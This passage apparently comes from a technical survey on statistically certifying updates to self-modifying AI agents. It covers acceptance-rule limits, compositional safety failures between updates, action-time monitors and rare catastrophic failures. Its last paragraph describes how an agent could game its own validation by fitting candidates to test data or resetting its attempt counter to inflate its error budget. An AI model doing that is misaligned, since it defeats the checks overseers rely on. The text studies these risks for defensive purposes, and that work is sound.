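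The rule also has a performance ceiling, because it treats the whole permitted change on the other tasks as a possible loss, even if the candidate does no harm there. Suppose d is 0.05, the error allowances total 0.02, and each task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds on 93.3 per cent of tasks could gain at most 0.067 by fixing every failure, but the rule subtracts 0.047 for possible losses and 0.02 for errors, so it can't accept any further change. An alternative rule measures the losses each candidate causes, and it can accept some improvements above this ceiling. Evaluation still takes more test runs as the remaining gains shrink. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the expected number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one. For the alternative rule, they show that a number growing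 roughly as 1/u² is enough.

If the mix of tasks changes over time, the guarantee weakens by the sum of the total variation distances between successive mixes. A shift of 0.01 can lower an unchanged agent's expected score by as much as 0.01, so ten such shifts could cancel the gain of 0.1 in the example above. Users may also change what they ask for in response to an update. Cai and colleagues give a correction for this, but it requires a bound on the effect before deploying the update.

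In an experiment on data-science programming tasks, validation rejected many candidates that seemed useful. Three methods of generating changes produced 96 outputs each. On separate tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of these outputs met the target for an acceptable change, although the uncertainty was large. Only 2 of the 288 passed validation, which used 48 tasks per candidate. One rejected candidate had an estimated L of 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but its lower confidence bound was 0.038. Repeated runs later gave a bound of at least 0.055 on its overall gain on a fixed set of tasks.

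A correctly accepted update can also prevent later ones. Cai and colleagues construct a case where the first change improves the agent but leaves it unable to generate any further useful change. According to their paper, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) guarantee that a self-modifying agent will improve if it validates its changes and there is a limit on the capacity of the models it can turn itself into. Capacity is the variety of patterns a class of models can fit. Without a limit, a model may fit any finite data set perfectly and still fail on new data. A test on fresh data protects the agent from adopting such a model, because the test's error rate doesn't depend on how many models the agent searched. But if the agent can propose only overfitted models, it will stop improving.

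Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (July 2026) uses this kind of test inside a larger agent design. One of its controllers builds on Statistical Gödel Machines. According to Wu and colleagues, Sengupta distinguishes the established statistical parts from their combination in an agent whose updates change the tasks it faces, and does not prove that the combination is safe.

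### Updates that are unsafe only together

Two updates can each be safe when added to the original agent but unsafe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, illustrate this with an agent whose rules give an authorised group access to stored bank accounts. One update changes the prompt to add Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to an account, because the first doesn't store one and the second doesn't authorise him. With both, he can access the account.

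To find out how often individually safe updates are unsafe together, the researchers used existing methods to update one agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, with no attacker involved. They counted a pair of updates only if the original agent was safe and each update alone kept it safe and just as useful. On three safety benchmarks, the pair was unsafe in 22 of 157 cases (14 per cent), 2 of 11 (18 per cent) and 19 of 1,243 (1.5 per cent). Of 716 eligible sets of three updates, 18 were unsafe although every smaller combination was safe. The rates vary so much because the benchmarks contain very different tasks, so they don't predict how often the problem would occur in other agents.

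The union bound does not help in these cases. It combines the probabilities that individual certificates are false, but every certificate may be true, because each one applies only to the original agent with a single update.

A procedure that adopts one update at a time and tests the whole resulting agent, as Statistical Gödel Machines do, tests each new update together with the earlier ones. But it can detect a harmful interaction between two updates only if a test task triggers it. If the interaction occurs on one task in 1,000, a test with 512 tasks misses it 60 per cent of the time. Even when the test includes one such task, a single failure barely changes the average score.

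Testing every combination of versions quickly becomes impractical. With 20 stored versions each of memory, prompts and tools, there are 9,200 combinations of two or three components, and each new version adds 440 more. Zhang and colleagues instead map which components can interact, and use a monitor to check a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. In their experiments, at most 1.27 per cent of eligible cases ended in a compositional failure, and the monitor checked only 20 to 34 per cent of the agent's actions.

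### What a passed test leaves open

The tests in this section that compare average scores can all accept an update that occasionally causes a catastrophic failure. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and an update raises the usual score by 0.01 but fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks. Even if that failure scores 0, it lowers the average by at most 0.0001. The update still improves the average, so accepting it is correct by this measure, and more data would make acceptance more likely. To rule out such failures, an engineer needs a separate constraint on their probability. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 trials without a catastrophic failure to show that such failures occur less than once in 10,000 tasks.

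The test also doesn't check whether the score measures what the engineer wants, and even a small change to the score can reverse the result. Suppose a new controller scores 1 point higher than the old one in nine rollouts out of ten and 20 points lower in the tenth, for an average loss of 1.1 points. If the engineer limits each difference to between −1 and 1 so that a standard test applies, the average becomes a gain of 0.8. The test would then correctly certify that the limited score improved, even though the original score fell. Wu and colleagues warn that such a certificate doesn't support any claim about the original score.

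Finally, the theorem assumes that the system cannot alter its own test. Wu and colleagues require a protected layer that contains the scoring code, the test itself and the record of attempts, and that controls access to the test data. An agent with access to the test data could choose candidates that fit them, and one that could edit the record could regain its error budget. Resetting the counter from attempt 40 to attempt 1 would raise the permitted error about 800-fold, from 0.00003 to 0.025. Any change to this layer needs its own safety argument, because the existing certificates depend on the old version of the test.
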